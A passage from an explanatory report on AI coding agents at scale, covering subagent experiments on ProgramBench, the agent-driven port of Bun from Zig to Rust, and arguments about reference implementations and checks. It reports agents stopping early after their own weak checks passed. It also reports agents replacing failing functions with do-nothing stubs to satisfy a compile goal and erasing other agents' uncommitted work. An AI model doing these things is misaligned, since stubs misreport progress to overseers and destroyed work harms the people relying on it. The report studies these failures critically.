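| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | 4.7 | 2.6 times |

These gains are small next to the variation between runs. When GPT-5.6 Sol worked alone on the same ProgramBench task twice, its two scores differed by about 7 points on average, though the median difference was 2.6. On 10 of the 30 tasks, the gain from subagents changed sign when the researchers repeated the comparison. One program accounted for more than half of GPT-6.1 Sol's 4.7-point gain. A single agent did at least as well for the same money. Using a cheaper model for the subagents gave worse results than using no subagents.

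A smaller test with Claude Opus 5.5 gave similar results. Subagents added 4.7 points on ten ProgramBench tasks at 3.1 times the cost. On ten NL2Repo tasks, they lowered the average by 4 points, almost entirely because of one library.

### What the subagents were doing

On ProgramBench, the gains were larger on hard tasks. On atlas, for example, a tool for managing the structure of databases, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47% of the hidden tests alone and 77% with subagents. The main agent still wrote all of the final code, while the subagents ran the original program on different inputs and reported what it did.

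Lyu and colleagues therefore tried a much cheaper approach. They added two sentences to the single agent's instructions. The first told it to run every command and option of the original program and record the results before writing any code, and the second told it to check each recorded result before finishing. With these instructions, the agent passed 75% of the tests on atlas and cost $3.80, compared with $2.20 for the ordinary single agent and $31 for the run with subagents.

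It worked because the single agent had been stopping too early. The researchers read 17 of its runs on hard tasks, and each ended right after one of the agent's own checks passed. On skeema, another database tool, those checks never connected to a database. This is good evidence that agents' low scores on ProgramBench come partly from how little they test the original.

The results across 16 hard tasks are less dramatic, and they change with the model:

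| Model | One agent | Gain from subagents | Gain from the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | +8.8 points | +6.7 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | +6.0 points | +0.8 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | +2.8 points | −1.5 points |

Even GPT-5.6 Sol's average gain of 6.7 points comes almost entirely from five programs, including atlas, and its median gain was 1.3 points. GPT-6.1 Sol, the newest of the three, works for about twice as long as GPT-5.6 Sol before it stops. It passes 88% of the atlas tests without subagents, and using them adds only 2 points. A team that adopted subagents for GPT-5.6 Sol and has since switched to GPT-6.1 Sol might be paying for very little benefit.

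For the instruction to help, the agent also needs something reliable to check against. NL2Repo has no original program to run, so the researchers told the agent to check every example in the specification instead. The agent's score fell on all four libraries they tried.

In a trial with sqlparse, an NL2Repo library for reading database queries, visible tests removed the advantage of a team with subagents over a single agent. Without visible tests, the single agent passed 71.5% of 368 hidden tests and the team passed 82.0%. When the agents could see 93 other tests, the single agent passed 86.7% and two teams passed 86.1% and 87.0%. The visible tests improved the single agent's score more than using subagents did, but the trial covered only one library with very few runs.

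### When nobody is allowed to stop early

In the study's third experiment, a message told the agent to carry on each time it stopped, until its time ran out, so stopping early can't explain a gap between these runs. A single agent had up to 20 hours. A main agent with up to 20 subagents usually had 4 hours, because it spent money much faster. The main agent's instructions were also stricter than in the first experiment. It had to hand out scoped tasks, giving each subagent its own files, the behaviour to match and a way to check the result, and it could never let two subagents write to the same file.

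The runs covered three hard programs:

| Program | Lead of the team at equal cost, GPT-5.6 Sol | The same, GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| delta, which displays differences between files | +8.7 points | +10.3 points |
| lightningcss, which compresses web style sheets | about +2 points | +1.4 points |
| solar, a compiler for the Solidity language | about −11 points | −6.7 points |

Only the lead on delta is clearly larger than the variation between runs. Lyu and colleagues treat this lead as a case study because it comes from one long run per set-up. They had also chosen delta because subagents had helped there before.

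Fresh context may explain that lead. To test this, the researchers took a single agent's code after 8 to 12 hours, when progress had slowed, and continued from it in two ways. One run kept the agent's old conversation, with automatic summaries. The other started a new session with an empty context every three hours. The fresh sessions gained more in the first hour in all six comparisons, but the difference was less than a point with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the final scores were close in five of the six.

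The exception was GPT-6.1 Sol on delta. The old session spent its first hour checking syntax highlighting, the one unfinished item in its notes, and six hours later it still passed the same tests. The new sessions read the notes and the manual, tried a wide range of options, and gained 10 to 20 tests within half an hour. After $153 of total spending, the two chains of fresh sessions had reached 91.7% and 89.3%, and a team starting from scratch had reached 90.1%, compared with 82.5% for the agent that kept its conversation. In this case, one agent that regularly started again could achieve most of the team's gain.

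### Modular code, and where the divisions failed

With GPT-5.6 Sol on delta, fresh context didn't explain the team's lead, because fresh and old sessions both stayed at least 5 points behind. The single agent wrote all 7,728 lines of its code in one file, while the team wrote 22 files, the largest with 12% of the lines. Across the three programs, the team's functions were simpler, with an average complexity of 16 compared with 26 for the single agent. The original programs averaged 4.5.

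This fits the idea that dividing the work produces modular code, which is then easier to improve, but nobody varied the code's structure on its own. On lightningcss, GPT-5.6 Sol also put everything in one file when it worked alone, and it did as well as the team by the end. The team's instruction to split the work into modules could have helped by itself, so the researchers gave the same instruction to a single agent on delta. The instruction accounted for at most a quarter of the team's lead after 4 hours. Newer models also divide their code more without help. In the long runs, the median single agent wrote 1 file with GPT-5.6 Sol and 21 with GPT-6.1 Sol.

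Teams damaged their own work more often than single agents did. With GPT-5.6 Sol, teams permanently lost about 14 passing tests an hour, compared with 1.4 for single agents. The team runs had 15 coupling breaks, in which a change to a shared step rejects valid input. Nine of these arose without any agent editing or calling a subagent's code, so most were not caused by one subagent's code conflicting with another's.

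On solar, the main agent added a rule that rejected any string followed by a line break. Every line that imports another file in Solidity ends that way. The agent then ran 27 checks, all on one-line programs, and they passed. It soon added a second faulty rule. The two rules were the main reason that 160 tests began to fail within half an hour, and 157 of them were still failing at the end. When the researchers gave the finished code to four new sessions, each wrote longer test programs and ran into the line-break fault within 38 minutes. Two more team runs on solar broke fewer tests but still finished behind the single agent, so these failures explain only part of the result.

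Using a team of agents on code that has no internal boundaries can also fail. In one trial, a main agent with subagents took over the single-file version of delta. It merged one subagent's work into the 7,455-line file and left merge-conflict markers in the code. The program no longer compiled, so its final score was zero.

A sensible division of work can still leave out something that more than one part needs. In an extra trial with GPT-5.6 Sol on lua, a program that runs code in the Lua language, the main agent kept the core and assigned each of the nine standard libraries to its own subagent. The libraries passed a few tests that a single agent's version failed. But two of them, for debugging and for pausing and resuming functions, need the core's record of which functions are currently running, and no agent's task included making that record available. The single agent, which had twice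 as long, passed 76 tests that the team failed, and 69 of those depended on access to the record.

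## A production port with a full test suite: Bun from Zig to Rust

The agents that ported Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust in May 2026 could read Bun's original source code as well as run it, whereas Lyu and colleagues' agents had to work out what a program did by running it. The Bun agents also had a huge test suite, a strict compiler, a large budget and Bun's creator watching them. Few teams could offer agents better conditions, so the mistakes that still got through matter as much as the speed of the port.

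Bun runs JavaScript and TypeScript programs outside a web browser. It also installs packages, prepares code for websites and runs tests, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Most details of the port come from Jarred Sumner, who created Bun. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, that the Bun team now works there, and that a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 did much of the port. The main source on the port therefore works for the company that owns Bun and makes the model, though outsiders can inspect the code.

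Bun was ported to Rust because of memory bugs. In Zig, programmers have to release each piece of memory themselves. If they forget, the program's memory use slowly grows, and if they release memory twice or use it after releasing it, the program can crash. Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes. Programmers can switch off some of its checks by marking code `unsafe`.

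### Tests that work for any language

Bun's tests are TypeScript programs that Bun itself runs. A simple one could look like this:

```ts
test("reads a number from a settings file", () => {
  expect(Bun.TOML.parse("days = 3").days).toBe(3);
});
```

It doesn't depend on whether the code behind `Bun.TOML.parse` is in Zig or Rust. If the tests had called Zig functions directly, the agents would have had to translate the tests too, and could have made the same mistake in a test as in the code it checks.

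On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests, which made 1,386,826 checks. The second figure counts each time a check runs, so a check inside a loop that repeats 100 times counts as 100 checks.

Sumner also left the agents few design decisions. The Rust version was to keep the Zig version's architecture and behaviour, as if a program had translated it, and making it more like ordinary Rust could wait. Sumner chose to port everything at once because a gradual port would have needed temporary code to connect the two languages.

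### From the porting guide to the merge

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a guide of about 600 lines. Gergely quotes the guide in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* For example, it bans Rust's standard file and network functions because Bun has its own.

Agents then went through the data structures in the Zig code and recorded in a table how long each piece of memory had to last. *Lessons learned* (michaellady, 2026) reports that the table had 2,253 rows and that the harness had each agent look up the rows for its file. Agents could therefore make the same decisions about shared memory without communicating. michaellady analyzed the merged code as an outsider, relying on AI agents, and has already had to correct one claim in the analysis.

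Next came a trial on three files. For each, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. Sumner used this arrangement for most of the port:

| Stage | What the agents worked through | What had to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 1,448 Zig files | Reviewers checked each new file |
| Compilation | About 16,000 compiler errors | The Rust compiler accepted the code |
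| First runs | Crashes in Bun's commands | Each command ran |
| Local tests | Failing test files | The tests passed |
| CI | 972 failing test files at first | The suite passed on six platforms |

At the peak, about 64 agents were working at once, 16 on each of four copies of the project. They wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute, but none of the code worked yet. The harness then ran the compiler on the program of more than half a million lines, sorted the errors by package and file, and gave them to the agents as thousands of small tasks.

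The reviewing agents worked in separate context windows and were told to find reasons why the code was wrong. One fault they caught involved a connection that an outside library took a moment to close. Rust's automatic clean-up released the connection's memory as soon as the function handed the connection over, so the library would have used the released memory and then released it again. The code had compiled without errors. Sumner gives three such examples but doesn't say how many faults the reviewers missed, so it's hard to say how much the reviewers contributed beyond the compiler and the tests.

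Two days after the first CI run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. All tests passed on Linux a day and a half later, and then on the other platforms. Sumner merged the port on May 14, 11 days after starting. It replaced 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments.

The model use would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents per line of Zig. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The $165,000 leaves out Sumner's own time and all work after the merge, so the comparison is somewhat biased in the agents' favor. The stable release came 14 weeks after the merge, though the team was also adding many features during that time.

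### What went wrong during the run

The first full translation run lasted about two minutes before the agents began to interfere with each other because they shared one copy of the project. One agent set aside all uncommitted changes, including other agents' work. Another brought a set of changes back, and a third erased everything not yet committed. Giving each agent its own copy would have filled the disk. Sumner had Claude rewrite the instructions to ban these commands and later split the agents among four copies.

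This may not have removed the danger completely. michaellady found that when changes from different agents conflicted, the harness used a setting that keeps one side's version and silently drops the other's. michaellady didn't show that any work was lost this way, and the final test runs would have exposed some losses.

Splitting the code into packages was harder. Bun's Zig code had compiled as a single unit, so any file could use any other. Sumner wanted about 100 Rust packages, called crates, to make compiling faster, but Rust doesn't allow two crates to depend on each other. If the package installer uses the network code and the network code uses the installer, neither can be a separate crate until someone moves the shared part elsewhere. Sumner had tried to untangle the Zig code just before the port, but many of these circular dependencies remained. One set of agents had to decide where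 the code belonged and another had to move it, and the 16,000 errors appeared only after that. Clear module boundaries were therefore the one favourable condition Bun lacked at the start.

The agents were told to get every crate to compile. This is a weak check, because a function that does nothing can pass it, and some agents replaced functions that had errors with stubs that did nothing. Some also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and both habits stopped within a few hours.

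Some of Bun's tests deliberately strain the computer, for instance by starting 10,000 processes. Sumner set limits on memory and processor use, but the machine still crashed several times.

### A line that disappeared from the release

By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions that the port had introduced, about one for every 28,000 lines of Zig, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One was in Bun's development server, which updates a web page while a programmer edits its code. Shortened, the Zig line was:

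```zig
assert(try graph.insertStale(file) == expected);
```

The Rust line was:

```rust
debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(file)? == expected);
```

Both lines add a file to the list of files to update, then check that it ended up in the expected place. The Zig line adds the file in every build of the program. Rust includes `debug_assert!` only in debug builds, which developers use for testing, and removes the whole line from the release builds that users normally get. This removes the check, as intended, but also the call that adds the file. As a result, the page failed with an error in some React projects when a file changed.

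Debug builds worked, so a test could catch the fault only in a release build. The test also had to use a React project with a particular kind of page and change a file in the right way. Since the suite passed, presumably no test did all of this. A coverage report from a debug build would have shown the line as tested. The line was valid Rust, so the compiler did not flag it, and the translation would have looked faithful to a reviewer comparing the two lines.

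Differential testing could have caught this if someone had run release builds of both versions on a React project that triggered the fault. But according to michaellady, the harness used the existing tests as its oracle and didn't record the old program's behaviour for comparison.

Another regression came from a placeholder that an agent had labeled as such in a comment, setting the size of a block of memory to 64 instead of 2,048. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects reached the new limit. michaellady reports that the harness's standard markers for unfinished work were all gone by the time of the merge. This placeholder had only the comment, not one of those markers.

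Sumner says the agents didn't skip or delete any tests. They did change some, because the Rust version uses less memory for deeply nested data. One test gave Bun a settings file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expected an error, but the new version read the file successfully. michaellady found that adjustments to such tests arrived in the last 48 hours before the merge and took them as a sign that the suite was being fitted to the new code. This change looks legitimate, but it shows that a test can fail because the program has improved, and someone has to recognise when that has happened.

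### How much Sumner supervised

The port was a watch-and-adjust run, like the one that produced the game maker. For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the agents' output for problems and had Claude change the loops that caused them. Sumner also read the porting guide, compared a lot of the Zig and Rust code side by side, confirmed that the tests were really running and tried the program by hand before merging.

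The merge added 1,009,257 lines. Nobody could have read them all in 11 days, because that would have required reading more than one line a second without sleep. michaellady also found that no other person had formally approved the change.

The agents sometimes worked alone. Gergely reports that they fixed compiler errors from midnight until 11:30 in the morning while the team slept. Each task was small, and the compiler could reject a bad fix immediately. But agents also replaced functions with stubs during this stage. If nobody had stepped in, the test suite would probably have exposed many of the stubs later, when they would have been harder to fix. The tests couldn't have recovered work that one agent had erased from another's files, or restarted a computer that had crashed.

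Gergely thinks others can repeat the port if they have an extremely robust test suite, a willingness to spend heavily without knowing the outcome, and a motivated engineer who knows the codebase very well. The last condition may be the hardest to meet. Sumner wrote the first version of Bun, had ported code between languages by hand, and could recognise a bad workaround from a few comments.

### Kelley's objections and the replies

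As the creator of Zig, Andrew Kelley also has an interest in how people see the port. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be good enough to check a million lines of unreviewed Rust.

A partial answer to Kelley is that the port needed the suite mainly to show that behaviour hadn't changed, which is easier than showing that a program has no bugs. A port that keeps an old bug is no worse than the original. Rust's compiler also catches some memory mistakes that the tests had missed. The word "unreviewed" isn't quite fair, since agents reviewed every translated file and Sumner read part of the code. But Kelley is right that passing the suite wasn't enough to show that the port was safe, because it still had 19 regressions.

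AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends the port as careful engineering, citing the guide, the trial, the reviewers and the corrections to the process. This answers the charge of carelessness well, but a careful process doesn't show which behaviour the tests leave out.

Kelley also argues that teams eliminate bugs by spending time finding them, whatever the language. Sumner's best evidence for Rust is the fix for a leak of about 3 MB each time Bun bundled a project. After 2,000 builds, the old version used 6,745 MB of memory and the new one used 609 MB. An earlier attempt to fix the leak in Zig had stalled because the team wasn't confident in it without automatic clean-up. However, the team also improved its leak detection after the port, so the result doesn't separate the effect of Rust from that of the extra work.

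Some of the disputes are about Bun's history and don't affect whether the agents translated the program correctly. Sumner says the team was already fuzzing Bun around the clock, while Kelley says the team had told Zig's developers that it wasn't fuzzing anything. A commenter on Hacker News suggested that both could be true if the fuzzing had begun recently. Kelley also says that Zig already supported the optimisation that Sumner credits for a speed gain of 2 to 5%, and that the work to shrink Bun didn't depend on Rust. Sumner largely agrees about the size, and attributes most of the initial reduction to overuse of a Zig feature.

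### Auditors' findings before the release

During the port, agents had looked for places where the translated code broke Rust's rule that while one part of a program has exclusive access to some data, nothing else changes it. Rust's optimiser can rely on that rule, but Bun often runs a user's JavaScript in the middle of its own work, and that JavaScript can change the data. The optimised program may then continue with an old value. michaellady reports that the agents examined 277 suspicious places and confirmed 23 faults by inspecting the machine code. One was still there two days after the merge. These faults depend on what the optimiser does and when the user's code runs, so ordinary tests can easily miss them.

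Shortly after the merge, a security review found 36 problems that an attacker might be able to reach. Some automatic repairs were unsafe, and the team dropped three of them. One would have introduced a new use-after-free bug, the kind the port was meant to prevent.

abhay-byte (2026), in *Bun Rust Rewrite*, summarises a public bug report about a function that Bun presented as safe but that could leave a program pointing at released memory. The proposed fix was to mark it `unsafe`. On Hacker News, one reply was that such flaws are normal in a first port from a language without Rust's checks, and that the team could correct them afterwards. That is reasonable for an unreleased version, but until then a programmer who relies on the compiler's guarantees can be misled.

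Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), generated by AI a week after the merge, counted 13,365 `unsafe` blocks and estimated that about 9,300 could become safe code. It gave priority to functions wrongly labelled safe. In July the codebase still had about 13,000 `unsafe` markers, though the code inside them made up only about 4% of the Rust lines. Most of that clean-up therefore remained to be done when Sumner described the port as a success.

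### Users' experience before and after version 1.4

Claude Code switched to the Rust version on June 17, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) inspected a copy of Claude Code and confirmed that it contained the new version. Millions of people have used it without widespread complaints, which is good evidence that the port works in the parts of Bun that Claude Code needs, but little evidence about the rest.

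The database company Prisma also adopted the Rust version before its stable release. Prisma's service puts idle programs to sleep, and with the old version, a program that woke up could wait forever for database connections that no longer existed. The Rust version passed the same test. A faithful translation wouldn't fix a mistake in how a program counts its connections, so the fix probably came partly from other changes.

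The stable version came out on August 20. *Bun 1.4* (Sumner, ciro and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,900 fixed issues since version 1.3.0 and 1,517 more passing tests from Node.js, the older program that Bun aims to replace. Peak memory use fell by 13 to 48% in the team's server tests. But the release also changed how Bun manages memory and added many features, so these figures don't measure the effect of the port alone.

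It is also hard to tell whether the port caused the bugs. Two weeks later, *Bun v1.4.1* (Sumner, 2026) listed 202 fixed issues, at least five of them regressions from version 1.4.0. In one, Bun exited before a network connection was ready, which broke a popular testing tool. In another, Macs couldn't find some addresses on a company's private network. All five affected functions that Bun copies from Node.js. The team had also changed that area extensively, and the release notes don't show whether the port or the newer work caused the regressions.

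Bun reports that the next release, 1.4.2, fixed two regressions introduced in 1.4.1. One stopped some programs from loading. The other, which Rust's rules didn't prevent, kept data in memory longer than necessary. The translation can't have caused either directly, since both appeared after it had shipped. They are ordinary mistakes for a large project that changes quickly.

At least one user, Hulk in Public, left Bun because of how the team develops it, rather than because of a particular fault or either language (*I've Given Up on Bun*). Nobody seems to have published an independent audit of the stable version, so the best evidence about its remaining faults comes from Bun's own bug fixes.

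## The argument that agents scale only by division and reference implementations

The port of Bun, the C compiler and the programs that agents rebuilt for MirrorCode are among the largest jobs agents have done well. In each case, an existing program showed what the new code should do, and the agents could move forward one small repair at a time. These cases make it plausible, but don't prove, that agents can manage large projects only under these conditions.

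The best case for this view is a comment on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post from early 2026 by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt estimated that on programming tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas, agents could succeed half the time at work that would take a person between a month and several years. The commenter doubted that this showed much ability to run a long project, and argued that one could finish the same tasks by "delegating to a giant team of low-context humans". Without having to understand the whole program, each person would pick a failing test, look up the correct behaviour in the reference implementation, write the code, and run the other tests to make sure nothing else had broken.

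The commenter therefore suggests measuring a task by the smallest *T* for which an unlimited supply of people, each working on it for only *T* hours, could finish it. By that measure, a program that would take one person a year might be a task of a few days. The commenter would expect such a team to make many mistakes in whatever the tests didn't cover and to write code that is hard to maintain, which is roughly what agents do when they rebuild programs. Agents should be less impressive on work that is hard to divide in this way.

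Greenblatt broadly agreed. Neither of them claims that agents can handle large projects *only* in these conditions, but the stronger claim follows from four premises:

1. An unsupervised agent needs a check that it didn't write itself.
2. On large projects, such checks exist mainly where there is already a program or a full test suite to copy.
3. One agent's work gets worse as a project grows, so several agents have to divide it.
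4. Division works only along clear boundaries.

If all four are true, agents can do large projects unsupervised only where they have both something to copy and a clean way to divide the work.

### A program from one sentence

Projects that start from a short description, with nothing to copy, could provide a counterexample. The Anthropic engineer who had agents build the retro game maker later used a simpler version of that harness, with Claude Opus 4.6, to build a program for composing and recording music in a web browser. The harness started from a one-line request and still had a planner, a builder and an evaluator that tried out the running program. The run took about four hours and cost $124.

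In its first report, the evaluator praised the design but listed basic features that didn't work. A user couldn't drag clips of music along the timeline, the instruments had no control panels, and the effects had no visual editors. In the next round, the evaluator found that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound. By the end, the engineer could make a short song just by typing requests to an AI assistant inside the program. The assistant set the tempo and key, wrote a melody and a drum track, and adjusted the mix.

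Without a reference implementation, the agents had to decide what "finished" meant. Before each stage of the game maker, the builder and evaluator agreed in writing on what the builder would make and how the evaluator would verify it. The level editor stage had 27 criteria. The evaluator also graded each stage on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality, and a low grade on any of these failed the stage. The planner avoided technical details because the engineer worried that a mistake in the plan would spread to everything built on it.

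It's debatable whether this counts as a check that the agent didn't write, because the same model produced the specification, the code and the verdict. But the engineer found it far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a builder critical of its own work. The evaluator can also get evidence that the builder's reasoning can't provide. For example, pressing the record button shows whether the program captures any sound. The evaluator is much less useful as a second opinion on what the request meant.

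How much that matters depends on where the mistakes come from. Suppose a program has 200 requirements, the builder gets 20 of them wrong, and the evaluator usually catches 80% of mistakes. If the mistakes the evaluator misses are unrelated to the reasons the builder made them, 4 remain. If half of the 20 come from a misreading that both agents share, the evaluator misses all 10 of those and 2 of the others, so 12 remain. Comparing the program with a reference implementation on the right inputs would have exposed the misreadings. The first premise is therefore slightly too strict. An agent needs a check that makes different mistakes from its own, and an evaluator running on the same model only partly provides this.

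### The evaluator's faults

Besides excusing the faults it found, the early evaluator tested superficially, and even after several rounds of corrections it missed bugs in features that took several steps to reach. In the finished game maker, the engineer got stuck at a wall too high for the character to jump over. The evaluator for the music program couldn't hear, so it could check that a drum track existed but not whether it sounded good.

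In a related experiment on web page design, a builder revised each page 5 to 15 times, working towards an evaluator's score. The scores generally rose, but the engineer regularly preferred a version from the middle of the run to the last one. Telling the agents in the criteria that the best designs are "museum quality" also pushed the pages towards a similar look. An evaluator's score can be overfitted in the same way as a visible test suite, and the person who writes the criteria influences the result more than the one-line request suggests.

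The engineer says the music program is far from professional software. It shows that an evaluator can get agents from one sentence to a working prototype, which shouldn't be possible if the argument is right, but a four-hour build isn't a large project. The engineer who judged the result also designed the harness. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Did Google’s AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, stress that independent evaluation is important for demonstrations like this.

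### Making a check instead of inheriting one

The programmer Paul Dix says that people who play down the Bun port because the agents had an oracle are "selling this entire thing short" (*The end of programming*, quoted in Willison, 2026). He argues that AI can write highly complex software and keep refining it until it works, if people can build a verification system and give proper direction.

Dix is right that the port was no small feat. Even with tests to reject wrong code, an agent still has to write correct Rust, and Sumner started the port without expecting it to succeed. But Dix's claim is conditional on having a verification system, so Dix and the argument's supporters agree that agents need a good check. They disagree about whether it has to come from an existing program or can be built for the purpose.

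Greenblatt thinks agents can often write their own tests or performance measurements, and that this largely explains their success on checkable tasks. An agent writes these first, then spends a huge amount of effort improving the program against them. Some of the tests will be wrong, so several agents can write them separately and keep improving them as the work goes on. An occasional bad decision then does little harm, because a later test run is likely to expose it.

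Greenblatt tried this on two large software projects, and the agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work. In one project, they matched or beat an established closed-source program in some respects but left out features and introduced bugs. In the other, they were on track to produce something impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source equivalent. The code quality was low.

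The runs had some human supervision. Greenblatt spent an hour or two writing guidance on goals, measurements and infrastructure, and sometimes had to remind the agents of their priorities or tell them to keep going. They tended to treat the work as finished before trying the harder improvements. Greenblatt expects that 15 minutes of human advice a day would help a lot, because many of the agents' mistakes are obvious even to someone who barely knows the project.

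There is also reason to doubt that the agents' own tests were thorough. In TestSuiteBench, even the best agent's tests caught only a little over half of the inserted faults. That is enough to guide months of progress, but not enough to trust the result without checking it. Checking may now be the slow part of the job. In *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast*, the developer Willison estimates that agents can implement in three hours a specification that might once have taken a team three weeks, and concludes that the bottleneck has moved to testing.

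Existing software also helped in all these projects, even when the agents couldn't run it. Greenblatt's agents were competing with established products. A model can interpret the request for a "fully featured" music program only because people have written many such programs, along with manuals and reviews that describe their features. A planner asked for a kind of software that nobody has made before would have to guess much more. The second premise is therefore wrong if it means that a large project needs a particular program to copy, but it is closer to the truth if a well-known type of software counts.

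### One agent or many

The premise that a growing project forces a division of labour is becoming less true as models improve. In Anthropic's harnesses, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up early, so the builder needed regular context resets. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, so the engineer dropped the resets but still had the builder take one feature at a time. With Opus 4.6, the engineer dropped that rule too, and the builder worked coherently on the music program for over two hours.

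The engineer's first attempt to simplify the harness removed too much at once and produced worse results, so the engineer then removed one part at a time. The planner stayed because without it the builder started coding with no specification and made a program with fewer features. The evaluator became optional because it was worth using only on work the model couldn't yet do reliably alone, and the amount of such work shrank with each new model.

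Subagents also added much less on hard ProgramBench tasks with the newest model than with the oldest. Tom Adamczewski, who developed MirrorCode at Epoch AI, argues that a single agent can keep working through many times the length of its context window when the task is precise enough that it can always find out how much is left. Some of the apparent limit on project size may also come from agents stopping early. Factory, which sells coding agents, reports in *What it takes for coding agents to complete large software tasks* that the same model reproduced far more of each program when a system around it required it to meet a standard of completion.

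None of this refutes the comment about low-context workers, though. An agent that keeps summarising its history also divides the job, but into consecutive stretches instead of parallel ones, and it starts each stretch with only a partial memory of the last. Newer models weaken the case for using many agents at once, but the job still has to be one that an agent can continue after repeatedly losing context.

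Greenblatt's reply makes the commenter's measure more practical by limiting the total labour. An agent would have a one-week horizon on a task if it had a 50% chance of matching a team of people who each leave after a week and whose combined hours are capped at about 100 times what the job normally takes. Without the cap, a large enough team might eventually finish almost anything. Greenblatt adds that agents may be better suited to working this way than people are, because they can absorb a complicated situation very quickly if it is clearly written down.

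### Where large projects come apart

Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* argues that a big project doesn't split neatly into smaller ones, because a programmer who finishes one part also learns more about the rest. They might learn a trick for testing, or notice a small doubt about the design that, together with twenty others, eventually leads to a new approach. This knowledge can be hard to write down, so if a separate agent does that part and its memory then disappears, the knowledge is lost too.

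The writer gives examples from two companies. At the first, three people built the initial version of Writely, which became Google Docs, in about four months. They fixed problems as they arose and could keep the whole system in their heads. At the second, Scalyr, a team spent roughly 100 person-years on software for analysing computer logs. A senior engineer there might read through a month of faults and find one change that would prevent a whole category of them. A worker who fixes one failing test and then leaves would never see the pattern behind those faults.

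A commenter on Redwood Research's blog doubts that large projects are so hard to split, and would "weakly guess" that most tasks could break down into eight-hour pieces. The commenter is guessing, and the opposing view rests on one engineer's experience, so an experiment would be better evidence than either.

Completed projects suggest that agents can divide work even when the code isn't modular. Bun's Zig code and Cursor's browser were both tightly coupled, but agents could still split the work on each into separate pieces.

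The argument's two conditions aren't independent, because a thorough set of checks also divides the job by making each failure a separate small task. A team with such checks could therefore make a lot of progress without clean modules, although clean modules would still reduce conflicts and make the result easier for people to maintain.

Good checks don't always divide a job into smaller parts, however. Greenblatt also gave agents an AI research task of improving something that people had already optimised well. They made about as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week, mostly through small adjustments. They were bad at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue. Greenblatt expects similar trouble with programs that run across many computers at once and software that depends on clever algorithms, because neither is easy to build by accumulating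 small repairs.

### Work that people judge

If agents depend on checks they can run, they should do much worse on work that only a person can judge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of about an hour on METR's automatically scored tasks, but AI tools slowed software developers down in a trial where many tasks would take about that long. To explain the difference, METR's *Research Update* (2025) suggested that training on automatically scored tasks might make models better at those tasks than at the rest of a programmer's work.

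The Remote Labor Index is a more recent comparison, made up of real projects from Upwork, a website where people hire freelancers. The agent has no test suite to satisfy. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI explains that human graders compare the AI's work with the client's brief and the human work the client accepted, then decide whether the AI's version would probably have satisfied the client too. Most of the projects involve images, sound or other media, so the graders make a broad judgement instead of checking details.

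When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. Agents are evidently getting better quickly at work that has neither a reference implementation nor tests.

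The index is weaker evidence about large projects, because a freelance commission is usually much smaller than a compiler. It also measures more than the effect of missing checks. In one early failure that Burnham describes, the client wanted a Superman logo and the model produced a shapeless blob, probably because it couldn't draw. The 41.3% also isn't directly comparable with the launch scores on MirrorCode, which came from older models and a stricter rule for success.

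For an unsupervised run, the more important difference is whether the output shows which attempts failed. Fable 5.2's work would have disappointed the client on almost six projects in ten, and nothing in the finished files shows which ones. A failed attempt to rebuild a program at least comes with a list of the tests it didn't pass.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Percentages are a poor way to judge whether this gap is closing, because a model that already solves nearly all of a verifiable benchmark can't improve its score much however capable it becomes. A rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is therefore weak evidence that the gap is closing.

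Task length doesn't have that ceiling. In early 2026, Greenblatt estimated that the 50% horizon on easily checked tasks that need no new ideas was around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. He had expected it to be only 4 times as long. On tasks picked at random from the daily work of AI companies, the horizon was a half to a third as long as on METR's tasks. These figures imply a gap of 40 to 60 times between the most checkable work and ordinary work. They are one researcher's estimates, but they support Kapoor and colleagues' description. They also fit the rise in the Remote Labor Index, because Greenblatt saw little sign that the horizon on ordinary work was falling further behind the horizon on METR's tasks. The gap seems to have grown mainly because agents improved especially fast on verifiable tasks, while they kept improving on the others.

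### Why "most reliably" is better than "only"

These results contradict the claim that agents scale only by division and reference implementations. Agents have built working programs from one sentence, with an evaluator instead of a reference implementation. They have done months of work against tests they wrote themselves, and newer models need less help from subagents. A more defensible claim is that agents complete large projects most reliably when they have a check that can catch their misunderstandings and that turns the remaining work into a list of small failures.

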